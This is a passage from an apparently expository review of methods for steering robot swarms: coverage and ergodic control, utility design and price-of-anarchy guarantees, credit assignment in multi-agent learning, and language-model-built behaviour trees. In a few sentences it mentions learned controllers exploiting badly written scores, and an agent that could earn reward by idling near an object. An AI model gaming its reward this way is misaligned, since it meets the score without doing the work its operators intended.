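In simulations with five moving maps, this neighbour-only version had a total cost 3% to 31% lower than the plain centroid rule. On one map with a moving peak, its cost was 309.8, close to the exact central version's 306.4 and below the plain rule's 324.6. An earlier correction by Cortés and colleagues assumed that the map changed in a particular way, and on one of the five maps that assumption failed and the robots drove out of the working area. On one map, the matrix in the exact version briefly had no proper inverse and the robots moved erratically. Lee and Egerstedt therefore recommend the neighbour-only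 version, which they also ran on five small wheeled robots. They caution that comparing the methods' costs is imperfect because they all find local minima.

Their approach requires φ to be positive everywhere and to change smoothly. An outline with a hard edge does not meet that condition, so software has to smooth it before the robots use it.

*Distributed Dynamic Density Coverage for Human-Swarm Interactions* (Diaz-Mercado, Lee and Egerstedt, 2015) applied the method to maps made by people. It presented two ways for an operator to influence a team through a changing map without having to think about the number of robots. Pickem, Wang and colleagues then used the method in the Robotarium, a laboratory at the Georgia Institute of Technology where outside researchers can run experiments on small wheeled robots over the internet (*Safe, Remote-Access Swarm Robotics Research on the Robotarium*,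 2016).

In that test, a motion sensor tracked the operator's hands, and finger positions marked the important areas. A projector showed the resulting map on the arena floor. The operator gathered 12 active robots into two groups at the chosen places while three others charged, but did not choose which robots joined which group. The laboratory could also take input from a touchscreen or from an electroencephalogram, which records electrical activity in the brain.

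A separate safety program checked the robots' speeds about 20 times a second and changed them only as much as needed to prevent collisions. It could override the map, so even a very sharp peak could not pull robots closer together than the safety distance. An overhead camera tracked the robots and a central server ran the code, although the rule needs only information from each robot's neighbours. Pickem and colleagues present this as a demonstration. It shows that a person can steer a small swarm this way, but doesn't compare the method with other ways of steering.

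### Ergodic control

Coverage control assumes that a robot can usefully watch a whole cell from one place. If a drone's camera sees only the ground directly below it, parking the drone at the cell's centroid leaves most of it unseen, so the drone needs to move around.

A process is ergodic if its average over time matches its average over space, as Sun, Bilaloglu and colleagues (2026) explain in their review, *Ergodic Control and Controlled Diffusion for Robot Learning*. For a priority map, this means the share of time robots spend in each region should equal that region's share of the total weight. In the flooded town, this is the share-of-time reading, with robots spending 50% of their time in A, 33% in B and 17% in C.

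The method needs a way to measure how far the robots' time is from this target. Comparing time and weight at each point would not work, because a path is a thin line that misses almost every point on the map. In 2011 George Mathew and Igor Mezić published a measure that compares broad patterns first and fine details afterwards. It describes both the map and the robots' paths as sums of cosine waves, from waves as wide as the working area down to short ripples. The measure is

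E = Σ_k Λ_k (c_k − φ_k)²

Here φ_k is the average height of wave k over the map, with each point counted by its weight, and c_k is the average height of the same wave along the robots' paths. If the two agree for every wave, the robots have divided their time in proportion to the map's weights. The factor Λ_k makes mismatches in finer waves count less. In two dimensions it equals (1 + ‖k‖²)^(−3/2), where k is the pair of wave numbers, one for each direction. With wave numbers from 0 to 9, a mismatch in one of the broadest waves counts more than 700 times as much as the same mismatch in the finest.

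A small example shows how this steers a robot. A, B and C lie side by side in a strip, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, and one wave is high at A's end and low at C's end. The map's average for this wave is 0.28. Drones that have divided their time equally average 0, so they need to spend more time towards A. Drones that have only been in A average 0.83, so they need to go towards C. The next wave compares the two ends with the middle. Its average on this map is exactly 0, because the average weight of A and C equals B's weight.

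Abraham and Murphey (2018), in *Decentralized Ergodic Control*, worked out how each robot can choose its own movements. The robot simulates where its current plan would take it over a short horizon, then works backwards along that path. For each moment, it calculates how much a small change in its position or speed would raise or lower E. These sensitivities, written ρ, lead to a new control:

u = u_default − R⁻¹hᵀρ

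The matrix h describes what the robot's controls can change. A wheeled rover, for example, can't slide sideways. R sets the penalty for departing from the current plan. The robot picks the moment when a change would reduce E most quickly, decides how long to apply it, and then repeats the process.

To calculate E for the group, a robot needs to know where the others have been and where they intend to go. The robots exchange their values of c_k rather than whole paths, and each averages its values with its neighbours'. Repeated averaging spreads the group's values to every robot, as long as the network connects them all. With ten waves in each direction, there are 100 values, which take up 800 bytes at double precision. Neither this amount nor the work each robot does grows with the size of the team.

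In simulations with three quadcopters, the decentralised version reduced E more slowly than a central one for the first few seconds, while the robots' averages were still converging. After that, it did about as well. In another simulation, three quadcopters found four hidden targets within 10 seconds, although each could sense only a small circle around itself.

The 50%, 33% and 17% describe the whole group's time, so they may not hold for any single drone. One drone could spend the whole hour in C and another in A. In a corridor that Abraham and Murphey simulated, each robot's path matched the map poorly, but the group as a whole matched it well.

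The shares are also long-run averages, over a period that depends on the robots' memory. Abraham and Murphey let the robots forget movements older than a set time, and suggest starting with a memory twice as long as the planning horizon. If the memory is shorter than the horizon, the robots only spend time where the weight is high. If it is very long, old movements keep counting after the operator changes the map. Drones that had just spent half an hour in A would spend most of the next half hour in other regions, even if the operator had redrawn the map because A had become urgent. E also doesn't depend on the order of visits, so it can't express urgency.

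The two methods also differ when a robot loses contact. Under coverage control, a robot that detects no neighbours treats the entire map as its cell and heads for the overall centroid. Several isolated robots would all go to the same point, even though that point might be unimportant. Under ergodic control, an isolated robot tries to cover the whole map. This duplicates work, but the robots still visit the important regions.

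### One command in the OFFSET system

*Ergodic Specifications for Flexible Swarm Control* (Prabhakar, Abraham and colleagues, 2020) describes an earlier field experiment in OFFSET, the DARPA programme that ended with the 174-vehicle trial. The researchers connected a touchscreen to a small team of rovers running decentralised ergodic control. The screen varied its friction under the operator's finger, giving buildings and other objects on the map different textures so that the operator could find places without looking down.

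To give a command, the operator double-taps the screen, shades an area with a finger, and double-taps again. The software gives every shaded point a value of 1 and every other point a random value below 0.001, so that the rovers still cover the rest of the area a little. It scales the map to a square with sides of length 1, makes the values add up to 1, and describes the result with ten cosine waves in each direction. Each rover compares this description with the group's movements and plans a path that reduces the difference. The rover's obstacle-avoiding planner then follows that path.

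This interface can't express weights of 3, 2 and 1, because every shaded point gets the same value. An operator who shaded all three regions of the flooded town would give each a third of the drones' time. To get 50%, 33% and 17%, they would have to shade all of A, two thirds of B and a third of C, preferably in a scattered pattern so no part of C was left out.

The rovers can also change the map themselves. If a rover finds an object the team should secure, the software adds a peak there. If it finds a device that disables robots, the software adds a dip, and the other rovers receive the new location over the network. In one simulation, six quadcopters avoided a disabling device, responded to an operator who shaded two areas, and then divided their time between a newly found object and the area the operator had marked elsewhere. In another, one robot could disarm such devices. Its map had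 a peak where the other robots' maps had a dip, so it approached the device while they stayed away.

The field tests used four rovers on a site with grass and concrete paths. The rovers changed their movements as the operator sent a series of new areas. When two rovers dropped out with hardware faults, the other two covered the whole map without a new command. The team also tested outdoors how the rovers responded to discoveries, but it simulated the discoveries. It first told the rovers that they had found an object to secure, and then that the same object was a disabling device. The team ran operator commands and discoveries as separate modes in the field and combined them only in simulation.

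The evidence from these tests is mainly the rovers' paths and maps of where they spent their time. It shows that the whole system worked outdoors, from touch input to the rovers' movement, but not whether people command a swarm better this way. A later virtual-reality study of operators helps to answer that question. *Scale-Invariant Specifications for Human-Swarm Systems* extended the approach to simulations with up to 50 robots. Those simulations support its claim that one drawing works for a team of any size, though simulated robots have fewer radio and hardware faults than a field team of that size would.

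### Background weight and blurring

Sun and colleagues list the question of where the target distribution comes from among the grand challenges of ergodic control. In the OFFSET system, the distribution came partly from the operator's touch input and partly from settings chosen beforehand. Two of those settings, the background value and the number of waves, can greatly change the command.

The background value looks harmless because it is so small, but it applies to most of the map. If the operator shades m cells out of N and every other cell has a background value b, the shaded cells hold this share of the total weight:

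m / (m + b(N − m))

If the operator shades 20 cells on a 30 by 30 grid (N = 900) with a background of 0.005, the other 880 cells have a combined weight of 4.4, and the shaded area gets 20/24.4, or 82%, of the robots' time. If the operator shades only 5 cells, the other 895 have a combined weight of almost 4.5, and the shaded area gets just 53% of the time, even though each shaded cell counts 200 times as much as an unshaded one.

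An operator could easily misread this, because a small, carefully drawn mark probably means that the operator is surer of the place, but the robots spend less time there than in a broad one. The background values that Prabhakar and colleagues used average about 0.0005, which would give the 20 cells 98% of the time and the 5 cells 92%. With a background this low, the robots follow the operator more closely but are slower to find anything the operator didn't know about.

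The grid's resolution can also affect how much time a command receives. Suppose the operator draws a line 20 cells long and one cell wide, perhaps along a street. On a finer grid of 60 by 60, the same line is 40 cells long and still one cell wide. With a background of 0.005, its share of the time falls from 82% to 69%, even though the operator made the same gesture. Software could prevent this by fixing the command's share of the time and setting the background to fit.

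The number of waves limits how much detail the robots can follow. With ten waves in each direction, the finest one takes about a ninth of the map's width to go from a peak to a trough, so anything much smaller gets blurred. A single shaded cell on the 30-by-30 grid turns into a bump about four cells wide at half its height, and its peak drops from 900 times the map's average to roughly 80. The blurred map also falls below zero around the bump, which the robots can't match because they can't spend negative time anywhere.

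The blur usually means that robots sent to a priority region spend some time in the streets next to the right one. It is more serious for a region they should avoid. If every part of the map has the same weight except for a strip one cell wide, which has none, blurring gives the strip about 70% of the ordinary weight, so the robots would cross it almost as readily as anywhere else. The peaks and dips that Prabhakar and colleagues added for discovered objects were much wider, with a standard deviation of a tenth of the map's width, and ten waves can represent a shape of that size well. On a site 300 metres across, however, that standard deviation is 30 metres.

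More waves would sharpen the map. Reproducing every cell of the grid exactly would take 30 waves in each direction, and each robot would then have to send its neighbours 900 numbers instead of 100. Because Λ_k gives the finest waves so little weight, the robots would also be slow to act on the added detail.

Silva, Kiran and Ayanian (2026), in *Anisotropic Diffusion-Driven Ergodic Coverage in Multi-Robot Systems*, take a different approach to sharp edges. Their software calculates, for each place, the difference between the time the robots have spent there and the time they should have spent. It then spreads this error across the map so that distant robots can respond to it, and each robot moves at constant speed in the direction where the need for visits rises fastest. An earlier method spread the error as heat spreads through a metal plate, equally in all directions, and that blurs the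 borders between important and unimportant areas. Silva and colleagues borrow a technique from image processing that spreads less where the error changes steeply. The strength of the spreading is

D = 1 / (1 + (s/K)²)

where s is the steepness of the error at that point and K is a setting. On flat ground D is 1. Where s equals K it falls to a half, and where s is three times K it falls to a tenth, so a sharp border mostly stays sharp.

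They compared the new method with the heat version and with a standard method based on cosine waves, using ten simulated robots and 50 runs for each test. On a map of sharply bounded shapes surrounded by zero weight, the new method matched the map fastest, and its robots crossed the empty areas less often. On a smooth map, it and the heat version performed about equally well. Even with the sharper edges, the robots still explored areas where the weight was low but changed gradually, not only the peaks.

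The setting K has to be chosen carefully, because too little spreading can make the robots move erratically. The borders are only preferences, so keeping robots out of an area entirely still requires a separate rule. In these simulations, the robots had no collision avoidance, and a central computer worked out where they should go. The robots therefore don't have to send each other cosine coefficients, but they depend on the central computer, a dependence that Abraham and Murphey's version was designed to avoid.

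## From the group's objective to each robot's own

Under coverage control, a robot that moves towards its centroid improves the group's objective without having to calculate it. Many tasks have no such rule, so the designer has to write a separate score for each robot. A robot that raises its own score may help or harm the group.

Covering problems show this most simply. Each region r has a value v_r, one robot is enough to cover it, and further robots there add nothing. The group's score, W, is the total value of the regions that have at least one robot. Ramaswamy, Paccagnan and Marden (2017), in *Multiagent Coverage Problems*, study designs in which a robot knows only the regions it can reach, their values and how many robots are in each. Its score is

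U = v_r · f(j)

where j is the number of robots in the region it chose, itself included. The designer picks the rule f, with f(1) = 1.

### Crowding

Suppose two drones can each go to region A, worth 6 points, or region B, worth 4. An obvious rule is equal sharing, f(j) = 1/j, which gives each of the j drones in a region 1/j of its value. A drone alone in A scores 6, but two drones there score 3 each. The second drone does better in B, where it scores 4, so the drones spread out and the group earns all 10 points.

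The operator then decides that A matters more and raises its value to 10. Two drones in A now score 5 each, more than the 4 that one would score in B, so both search A and leave B unsearched. The group earns 10 of a possible 14. By the original values, its result has dropped from 10 to 6. Both drones go to A once it is worth more than twice as much as B, but the operator's screen doesn't show that threshold.

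Equal sharing would also leave region C of the flooded town without a drone. With weights of 3, 2 and 1 and k = 2, the best split of ten whole drones is 4, 4 and 2. If the drones in each region share the credit equally for the loss they prevent together, they settle at 6, 4 and 0, and the expected loss is 36% higher than with the best split. This happens because a drone that joins region A gets part of the credit for searching that the others would have done without it.

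### Aligned objectives and marginal contribution

Robot objectives are aligned if a robot can improve its own score only by improving the group's. Tumer and Wolpert, in *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects*, call such a system "factored". Equal sharing is not factored. If A is worth 10 and B is worth 4, a drone that moves from B to A raises its own score from 4 to 5 but lowers the group's from 14 to 10. If A is worth only 6, no drone gains from that move, so the problem doesn't appear until the operator sends a stronger signal.

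One way to align the objectives is to score each robot by its marginal contribution, which is the group's score with that robot minus the group's score without it:

U_i = W(all robots) − W(all robots except i)

Robot i can't change the second term, so if it changes its choice while the others keep theirs, its own score and the group's change by the same amount. In a covering problem, a drone alone in a region scores the region's full value, and a drone that shares a region scores 0. If region A is worth 10 and region B is worth 4, a drone that shares A can gain 4 by moving to B, so the drones spread out and the group earns 14.

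Scoring each robot by its marginal contribution creates a potential game. In this kind of game, a single quantity, the potential, changes by the same amount as a robot's score whenever that robot alone changes its choice. If the robots take turns improving their scores, the potential rises each time. Because the number of possible arrangements is finite, the robots must eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, an arrangement in which no robot can raise its score by changing only its own choice.

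Under marginal contribution, the potential can be W, so the best arrangement for the group is always a Nash equilibrium. Equal sharing also gives a potential game, but with a different potential. A region worth v that holds j drones adds v(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/j) to it. With values of 10 and 4, this potential is 15 when both drones are in A and 14 when they spread out, so the drones reliably settle in A together, which is worse for the group.

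Taking turns matters even when the objectives are aligned. If both drones start in A and move at the same moment, each sees that B is free and goes there. Both then see that A is free and go back, and they could repeat this forever.

The centroid rule in coverage control is also aligned. The group's cost without robot i doesn't depend on robot i's position, so a step that lowers the group's cost raises the robot's marginal contribution by the same amount.

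### Why robots learn badly from the group's score

A designer could give every robot the group's score as its objective. Each robot's objective would then match the group's exactly, but a robot that learns by trial and error would have trouble detecting how its own choices affect the score. Suppose each robot's choice raises or lowers the score by 1, independently of the others. In a group of ten, the other nine typically shift the score by about 3 points, the square root of 9. In a group of 101, the others shift it by about 10, so a robot needs about 11 times as many trials to detect its own effect as it would in the group of ten.

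Wolpert and Tumer call the ease of detecting this effect learnability. In simplified form, it is

learnability = (change in the score due to the robot's own choice) / (typical variation due to the other robots)

A robot's marginal contribution usually has higher learnability than the group's score. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* explains that subtracting the score the group would get without the robot removes some of the noise from the other robots' activity. Learnability alone isn't enough, because a drone that scored points for flying in circles would learn quickly and do nothing useful.

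Tumer and Wolpert tested several scores on a problem with 100 imperfect measuring devices. Each device had a learning program that decided whether to include it, and the group's aim was to choose devices whose errors cancelled out. Programs that received the group's score learned poorly. A score called the aristocrat utility gave the best results. It takes the group's score and subtracts the average score the group would get over all the choices the program could have made. With 1,000 devices, it did about twenty times as well as a simple search that kept any random change that helped. A version closer to marginal contribution, which replaces the program's choice with a fixed one, did not benefit from the larger number of devices in the same way.

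### Aligned robots can still get stuck

Suppose drone 1 can go to A, worth 10, or B, worth 9.9. Drone 2 can only go to A or do nothing. The total is highest, at 19.9, when drone 1 goes to B and drone 2 goes to A.

If drone 1 starts in A, drone 2 adds nothing by joining it and stays idle. Drone 1 would lose 0.1 by moving to B, so it stays in A. The group earns 10, about half of what it could, even though both drones have aligned objectives. The group's score would rise only if both drones moved. Coverage control had the same problem with two islands, when eight drones stayed on one island and two stayed on the other.

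*The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) gives an example of the same form in which both regions are worth 1 and the group gets exactly half of the best score. It also proves that the worst-case guarantee for such games stays at one half when each player gives some weight to the group's welfare as well as its own score.

This trap is easy to escape, because drone 2 scores 0 whether it joins A or stays idle. If drone 2 sometimes picks A at random, drone 1 leaves for B. *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games* (2026) concludes from a related class of games that the worst equilibria are probably rare, and that players may avoid them by choosing at random among equally good actions. But the tie disappears if drone 2 can also reach region C, worth 0.1, because it then scores more at C than by joining A. The drones stay at A and C and score a total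 of 10.1 out of a possible 19.9.

### Guarantees and their price

The price of anarchy is the group's score at the worst Nash equilibrium divided by the best possible score. (Some papers invert this fraction, so one half becomes 2.) The price of stability is the same ratio for the best equilibrium. Each ratio is 1 when its equilibrium achieves the best possible score.

Vetta (2002), in *Nash Equilibria in Competitive Societies*, proved that the price of anarchy is at least one half in what he called valid utility games. *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI* (2024) lists the three conditions for such a game:

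- Returns diminish, so a robot adds no more to a larger group than to a smaller one.
- Each robot's score is at least its marginal contribution.
- The robots' scores add up to no more than the group's score.

The guarantee also requires that adding a robot never lowers the group's score. The one half comes from imagining that each robot in a group at equilibrium is joined by a copy, which does what that robot would do in the best arrangement. The combined group scores at least as much as the best arrangement. Because returns diminish, each copy adds no more than the original robot could score by switching to the copy's action, which at an equilibrium is no more than the robot already scores. Together, the copies therefore add at most the sum of the robots' current scores, which is at most the group's current score. So the best arrangement scores at most twice as much as the equilibrium.

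Like marginal contribution, equal sharing meets these conditions, even though its objectives aren't aligned. Its worst case in covering problems is slightly better than marginal contribution's, which guarantees 50%. By a formula in Ramaswamy and colleagues, equal sharing guarantees k/(2k − 1) when at most k robots can choose the same region, which is 67% for two robots and 53% for ten. A rule that Martin Gairing published in 2009 gives the highest possible guarantee, which approaches 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, as the group grows. No fast central algorithm can guarantee more than that for the standard covering problem unless P = NP.

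The table compares the three rules. The guarantees, and the version of Gairing's rule, are for regions that up to ten robots can choose.

| Rule | A worth 10, B worth 4 | Drone 2 can reach only A | Worst equilibrium, at least | Best equilibrium, at least |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing | 10 of 14 | 19.9 of 19.9 | 53% | 53% |
| Marginal contribution | 14 of 14 | 10 of 19.9 at worst | 50% | 100% |
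| Gairing's rule | 10 of 14 | 19.9 of 19.9 | 63% | 63% |

Marginal contribution and Gairing's rule each solve the example that the other gets wrong. Gairing's rule gives each of two robots in the same region 0.418 of its value. In the second example, that share is enough for drone 2 to choose A, which makes drone 1 move to B. In the first example, both drones choose A, because the 4.18 points each gets there is more than the 4 points in B.

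Ramaswamy and colleagues prove that if a rule of this kind guarantees more than half of the best score at every equilibrium, then in some problems the best arrangement is not an equilibrium, so the robots would leave it even if they started there. A designer who expects the robots to find good equilibria should probably choose marginal contribution, and one who worries about the worst case has a reason to choose Gairing's rule.

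More information removes the trade-off. In the last part of the paper, each robot compares the best free region it can reach with the best free region that others could fill if it displaced a neighbour. It uses marginal contribution if its own option is at least as good, and Gairing's rule otherwise. In the second example, drone 2 can't reach a free region, but drone 1 can reach B, which is empty. Drone 2 therefore switches to Gairing's rule and joins A, and drone 1 leaves for B. This combination of rules guarantees at least 63% at the worst equilibrium and makes the best arrangement an equilibrium too, but it requires information to travel along chains of robots.

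Returns diminish most sharply in covering problems, where a second robot in a region adds nothing. *Tractable mechanisms for computing near-optimal utility functions* (2021) gives a rule that guarantees at least 1 − c/e of the optimal value, where c measures how strongly returns diminish. In a covering problem c is 1, so the guarantee is again 63%. If c is 0.5, it rises to 82%.

### Do aligned objectives give the operator what they asked for?

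The argument that they do needs four premises:

1. The group objective captures the operator's intent.
2. The robots' objectives are aligned with the group objective.
3. The robots reach a good equilibrium.
4. The robots share the facts they need, including one another's choices.

The covering example gives a reason to doubt the claim about intent. Under marginal contribution, one drone still goes to each region when A's value rises from 6 to 10. That is correct if one drone is enough. But if the operator raised the value because A needed more drones, the crowding under equal sharing is closer to what they wanted. Marginal contribution preserves the group objective the designer wrote, even if the operator meant something else by the number.

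A group objective can also leave out conditions that people care about. In *Human Implicit Preference-Based Policy Fine-tuning for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in USV Swarm*, five simulated boats learned to defend an island and succeeded in 85% of games. They met three preferences less often: staying inside a set area (68% of the time), assigning one defender to each attacker (52%), and not crossing each other's paths (39%). The boats had never been scored on these preferences. Learned controllers can also exploit a badly written score.

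A robot's own objective doesn't have to align perfectly with the group's. *Strong Price of Anarchy and Coalitional Dynamics* (2013) describes a version of Vetta's result in which each player receives only a fraction γ of its marginal contribution. The guarantee is then γ/(γ + 1), which is 47% for γ = 0.9 and 33% for γ = 0.5. A designer who can only estimate contributions therefore loses little of the guarantee if no robot's score falls far short of its actual contribution.

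The claim about good equilibria depends heavily on diminishing returns. If it takes two robots to push a box, neither gains by going alone, so both staying away is an equilibrium with a score of zero. *Deriving the Pure Price of Anarchy for Networked Resource Allocation Games* (Singh and Brown, 2026) examines tasks in which one robot achieves something but each extra robot adds more than the one before. The best possible guarantee is n/w(n), where n is the number of robots and w(n) is how much they achieve together, compared with one robot alone. If w(n) grows with the square of n, the guarantee for ten robots is only 10%. The robots can get this guarantee by ignoring each other, so losing contact doesn't make the worst case any worse. Operators might do better to send robots to such tasks in teams, since the guarantee is low because each robot decides separately.

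Singh and Brown show that in covering problems, no scoring rule can guarantee more than 50% if even one robot can't see another's choice, down from about 63% with full information. If κ robots can't see anyone else's choice, the guarantee falls to 1/(1 + κ), though never below 1/n. With three such robots in a group of ten, the guarantee is 25%, but it can be slightly lower under marginal contribution if no other robot can see what those three chose either. If at least one robot in every pair can see the other's choice, marginal contribution guarantees 50% however many robots there are.

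A blind robot chooses as if no other robots were present. Suppose ten blind drones can each cover either their own neighbourhood, worth 9.9, or a town centre, worth 10. All ten go to the centre, whose value counts only once. An eleventh drone can see the others but can reach only the centre, so it adds nothing. The group earns 10, about 9% of the 109 it would earn if the ten blind drones covered their neighbourhoods and the eleventh covered the centre.

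This is close to the worst case in *The Price of Anarchy is Fragile in Single-Selection Coverage Games* (Seaton and Brown, 2021), which proves that any covering problem with a very bad equilibrium is close to one with an optimal equilibrium. If the operator raised the weights of the ten neighbourhoods from 9.9 to just over 10, every blind drone would go to its own neighbourhood and the group would get the best possible score. A tiny difference between two weights can therefore occasionally decide most of the outcome. Some randomness in the robots' choices also helps. In one of the paper's simulations, the robots averaged 9% of the best score when they almost always took the option that looked best, and 46% when they chose somewhat more randomly. With even more randomness, they wasted time on worthless options.

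In *The Impact of Information in Distributed Submodular Maximization*, Grimsman, Ali and colleagues (2018) find that when robots decide one after another, performance falls roughly in proportion to the size of the largest group whose members decide independently. If communication is limited, the best plan is to divide the robots into equal sets and let each robot see the earlier decisions in its own set.

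Crowding does less harm when extra robots still add value. In numerical tests by Singh and Brown, when a region's value grew with the number of robots there to the power 0.75, the guarantee stayed above half even if every robot was blind. A scoring rule designed for full information also did almost as well after failures as one designed for the damaged network, so designers may not need to predict which links will fail.

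### Learning what each robot contributed

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, robots try actions and gradually favour those that lead to higher rewards. Often the whole team receives a single reward, so a robot gets the same reward as its teammates whether its action helped, duplicated a teammate's or did nothing. Working out how much each robot contributed is known as the credit assignment problem. A natural answer is to use each robot's marginal contribution, which this field usually calls the difference reward.

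To calculate how much a robot's action contributed, the designer has to know what would have happened without it. *Measuring Counterfactual Credit in a Replayable Wildfire-Suppression Benchmark* (Moghaddasi, 2026) presents a wildfire simulator that can return to any moment and run it again. Eight agents (four hand crews, two bulldozers and two aircraft) fight a randomly spreading fire on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. After each step, the simulator repeats it without one agent's firefighting, and that agent's reward is the amount of extra burning that results.

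Both runs use the same random numbers for the spread of the fire, which is essential. In a test with separate random numbers, the variance of the rewards was 934 times as large, and almost half of the rewards were negative, as if fighting the fire had made it worse.

Moghaddasi trained the agents eight times with each type of reward and then tested them on thirty new fires. The burn score measures how much and how long the map burned, so a lower score is better.

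| Reward for each agent | Burn score |
|---|---|
| The team's reward | 26.6% |
| A point for each cell treated at or next to the fire | 24.7% |
| Difference reward from replay | 20.9% |
| Contribution estimated by a learned model | 27.0% |

The difference reward beat each of the other rewards in all eight paired runs. The reward for treating cells near the fire is easier to compute, but it gives every agent full credit when several treat the same cell, so it encourages crowding. When Moghaddasi changed the rules so that ground crews had to carry water and could start firebreaks from burned land, the difference reward did even better, with a burn score of 11.3% compared with 21.2% for the team's reward.

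The replay covers only one step, so an agent that clears a firebreak gets no credit for the fire it stops later. Replaying more steps would fix that but take more computation. A real swarm can't rewind a flood or a fire, so this kind of reward is mainly useful for training in simulation.

The learned model in the last row follows COMA, a 2018 method that predicts the team's future reward for each action an agent could take, then subtracts the average of these predictions, weighted by how likely the agent is to choose each action. This has the same form as Tumer and Wolpert's aristocrat utility, but uses predictions instead of the real group score.

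In the four trained models that Moghaddasi examined, those predictions explained 91% to 95% of the variation in the team's results, which is excellent by the usual test. But the credit the models assigned to individual actions was 9 to 16 times too large compared with replays of each action to the end of the fire, and 20 to 42 times too large in a more precise comparison at earlier moments. The models also ranked the 20 possible actions almost identically for hand crews, bulldozers and aircraft. In many cases they assigned credit to an action when every alternative led to the same result in all the replays.

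Most of the team's result depends on the fire, so a model can predict that result well while capturing little of what one agent changed. A software limit had also stopped half of the agents trained this way from learning, but removing it didn't help. Even with hundreds of replays per action, the results were too noisy to show which actions were best, so the finding covers only the size of the credit, not how the actions rank.

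Teams of language-model agents have the same problem with members that do little but share the reward. *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) estimates each agent's contribution to discourage this. Generating long texts again for every agent would take too much computation, so it uses comparisons that need less.

### Learning from human feedback

People can also judge behaviour directly, which helps when nobody can define a good score. In most methods, they rate the whole team, which brings back the credit assignment problem. If an operator marks a run as bad because two boats nearly collided, the rating doesn't show which boats were at fault.

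In the boat study, the evaluator could instead label each boat as good or poor. A reward model then learned to give good boats higher scores than poor ones from the same run. For staying inside an area, which concerns one boat at a time, the model predicted 99.9% of preferences correctly whether the labels were for individual boats or the whole team. For crossing paths, accuracy was 99.3% with individual labels and 80.6% with team labels. For matching defenders to attackers, it was 94.7% with individual labels and 84.0% with team labels.

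Further training with the individual labels raised agreement with the three preferences by 5 to 8 percentage points, though agreement on crossing paths still reached only 45%. The boats defended the island about as well as before or slightly better. A script written with ChatGPT supplied the labels according to fixed rules, so the study doesn't show how well people would judge individual boats. The researchers also didn't train any boats with the team-level model, so they compared the two kinds of feedback only on prediction.

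Even a clear team preference doesn't settle what each agent should do, as *Preference-Guided Cooperation in Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Its method takes the team's preference from outside and lets each agent learn its own. *Learning Coordinated Preference for Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a small example to show why this can help. Two agents do best when they keep a certain distance apart, centred on zero. If both have the same preference, the team scores −1.56 at best. Giving them suitable different preferences raises the score to −1.5, but swapping those preferences lowers it to −1.75, so different preferences help only if each goes to the right agent.

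*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Agent-Specific Preference* (2026) works in the other direction, learning a separate reward for each agent from preferences and combining these rewards into a group objective that rises when any one of them rises. In its tests, this method did about as well as rewards that experts designed by hand. But the agents' objectives can still conflict. If an agent raises its own reward by 1 and lowers a teammate's by 5, the group's score may fall.

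People can use ordinary language to specify which agent should change and how. In *M3HF* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a person watches recordings of agents playing Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game, and comments at most five times during training. A language model identifies which agent each comment concerns, chooses a reward template and fills it in. If the person says the red chef should be responsible for getting the onion, that chef receives a penalty equal to its distance from the onion.

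The program adds this term to the team's reward, so the chef's objective no longer fully matches the team's. The chef could earn reward just by standing next to the onion while the others wait for it to bring one. Wang and colleagues limit the damage from poor advice by giving older comments less weight and adjusting the weights based on how well the agents perform. Their method clearly outperformed the alternatives they tested.

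## From plays, logic and plain language to robot tasks

A priority map can't express everything an operator might want. In the flooded town, the emergency coordinator could radio an order to search the school first, keep two drones near the bridge and stay off the hospital roof. The operator could shade the school heavily and leave the roof blank, but the map can't show that the school comes first or that the bridge needs two drones, and a blank area only discourages the drones from crossing it. Before the drones can act on the order, the operator or some software has to translate it into tasks.

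To turn an operator's orders into robot tasks, a system can use a menu of prepared behaviours called plays, formulas in temporal logic, or a language model that reads the orders in plain language. Each method leads to different kinds of mistakes, and several recent systems combine methods.

### Plays

A play is a named group behaviour with a few blanks for the operator to fill in, such as a place or a number of robots. Miller and Parasuraman (2007) borrowed the idea from team sports, where a coach calls a play by name and the players already know their parts. They used it for what they called delegation interfaces, which let a person hand work to automation roughly as a supervisor hands it to staff. The teams in DARPA's OFFSET programme called their plays tactics and built them from simpler behaviours called primitives.

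If the drones' designer had prepared the right library, the operator could translate the coordinator's order into three plays:

- search (area: school; drones: 8)
- watch (place: bridge; drones: 2)
- avoid (area: hospital roof)

The software checks that ten drones are enough, picks the drones for each play and starts that play's local rules. Someone wrote and tested those rules beforehand, so the operator knows roughly what "watch" will do.

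None of the blanks specifies "first", so the operator has to call the school search before any other and then remember to call the next one. A behaviour tree can handle this ordering instead. It is a branching plan whose tips are single actions or checks. Some nodes run their branches in order, and others try one branch after another until one succeeds. To have the school searched first, the operator can use a node that runs "search the school" and then "search the rest of the town".

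*CommandSwarm* (Majeed and Majid, 2026) uses a language model to build such trees from spoken or typed commands. The software translates the command into English, and a safety filter rejects it if it looks dangerous or has nothing to do with the swarm. The language model then receives the command with a complete list of the actions and conditions it may use, and writes a tree. Before the tree reaches the simulated robots, a simple program called a parser checks it and rejects it if its structure is faulty or it contains an action that isn't on the list.

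The list alone did not make the model reliable. On 50 test commands, a model with 10 billion parameters produced no acceptable trees when the prompt contained no examples. After further training on 2,063 artificial pairs of commands and trees, it produced 36. With two examples in the prompt, it produced 47 acceptable trees before the training and 49 after.

A tree can pass the parser's check and still be wrong. Suppose the library has "go to" and "form a line" but no play for keeping a set number of drones in one place. If the model invents an action called "guard", the parser detects it. If the model instead sends all ten drones to the bridge, the tree passes because every action is in the library. Majeed and Majid also scored the trees on how closely their text matched a reference tree, but they caution that a close match doesn't establish that a tree has the right meaning. For example,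 a tree that swapped the school and the bridge would match the reference almost perfectly. None of the five commands they used to choose between models involves a number of robots or a landmark, so testing with those commands wouldn't reveal either mistake.

*Auto-HSI* (2026) uses a language model to write missing plays. The user describes a shape or motion in ordinary words and chooses a gesture to trigger it, and the model generates the code that runs on each robot. An operator who needs a "guard" play could then create one during the mission. But the new play wouldn't have been tested as a prepared one has, so the operator gives up some of the predictability that made plays attractive.

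### Temporal logic

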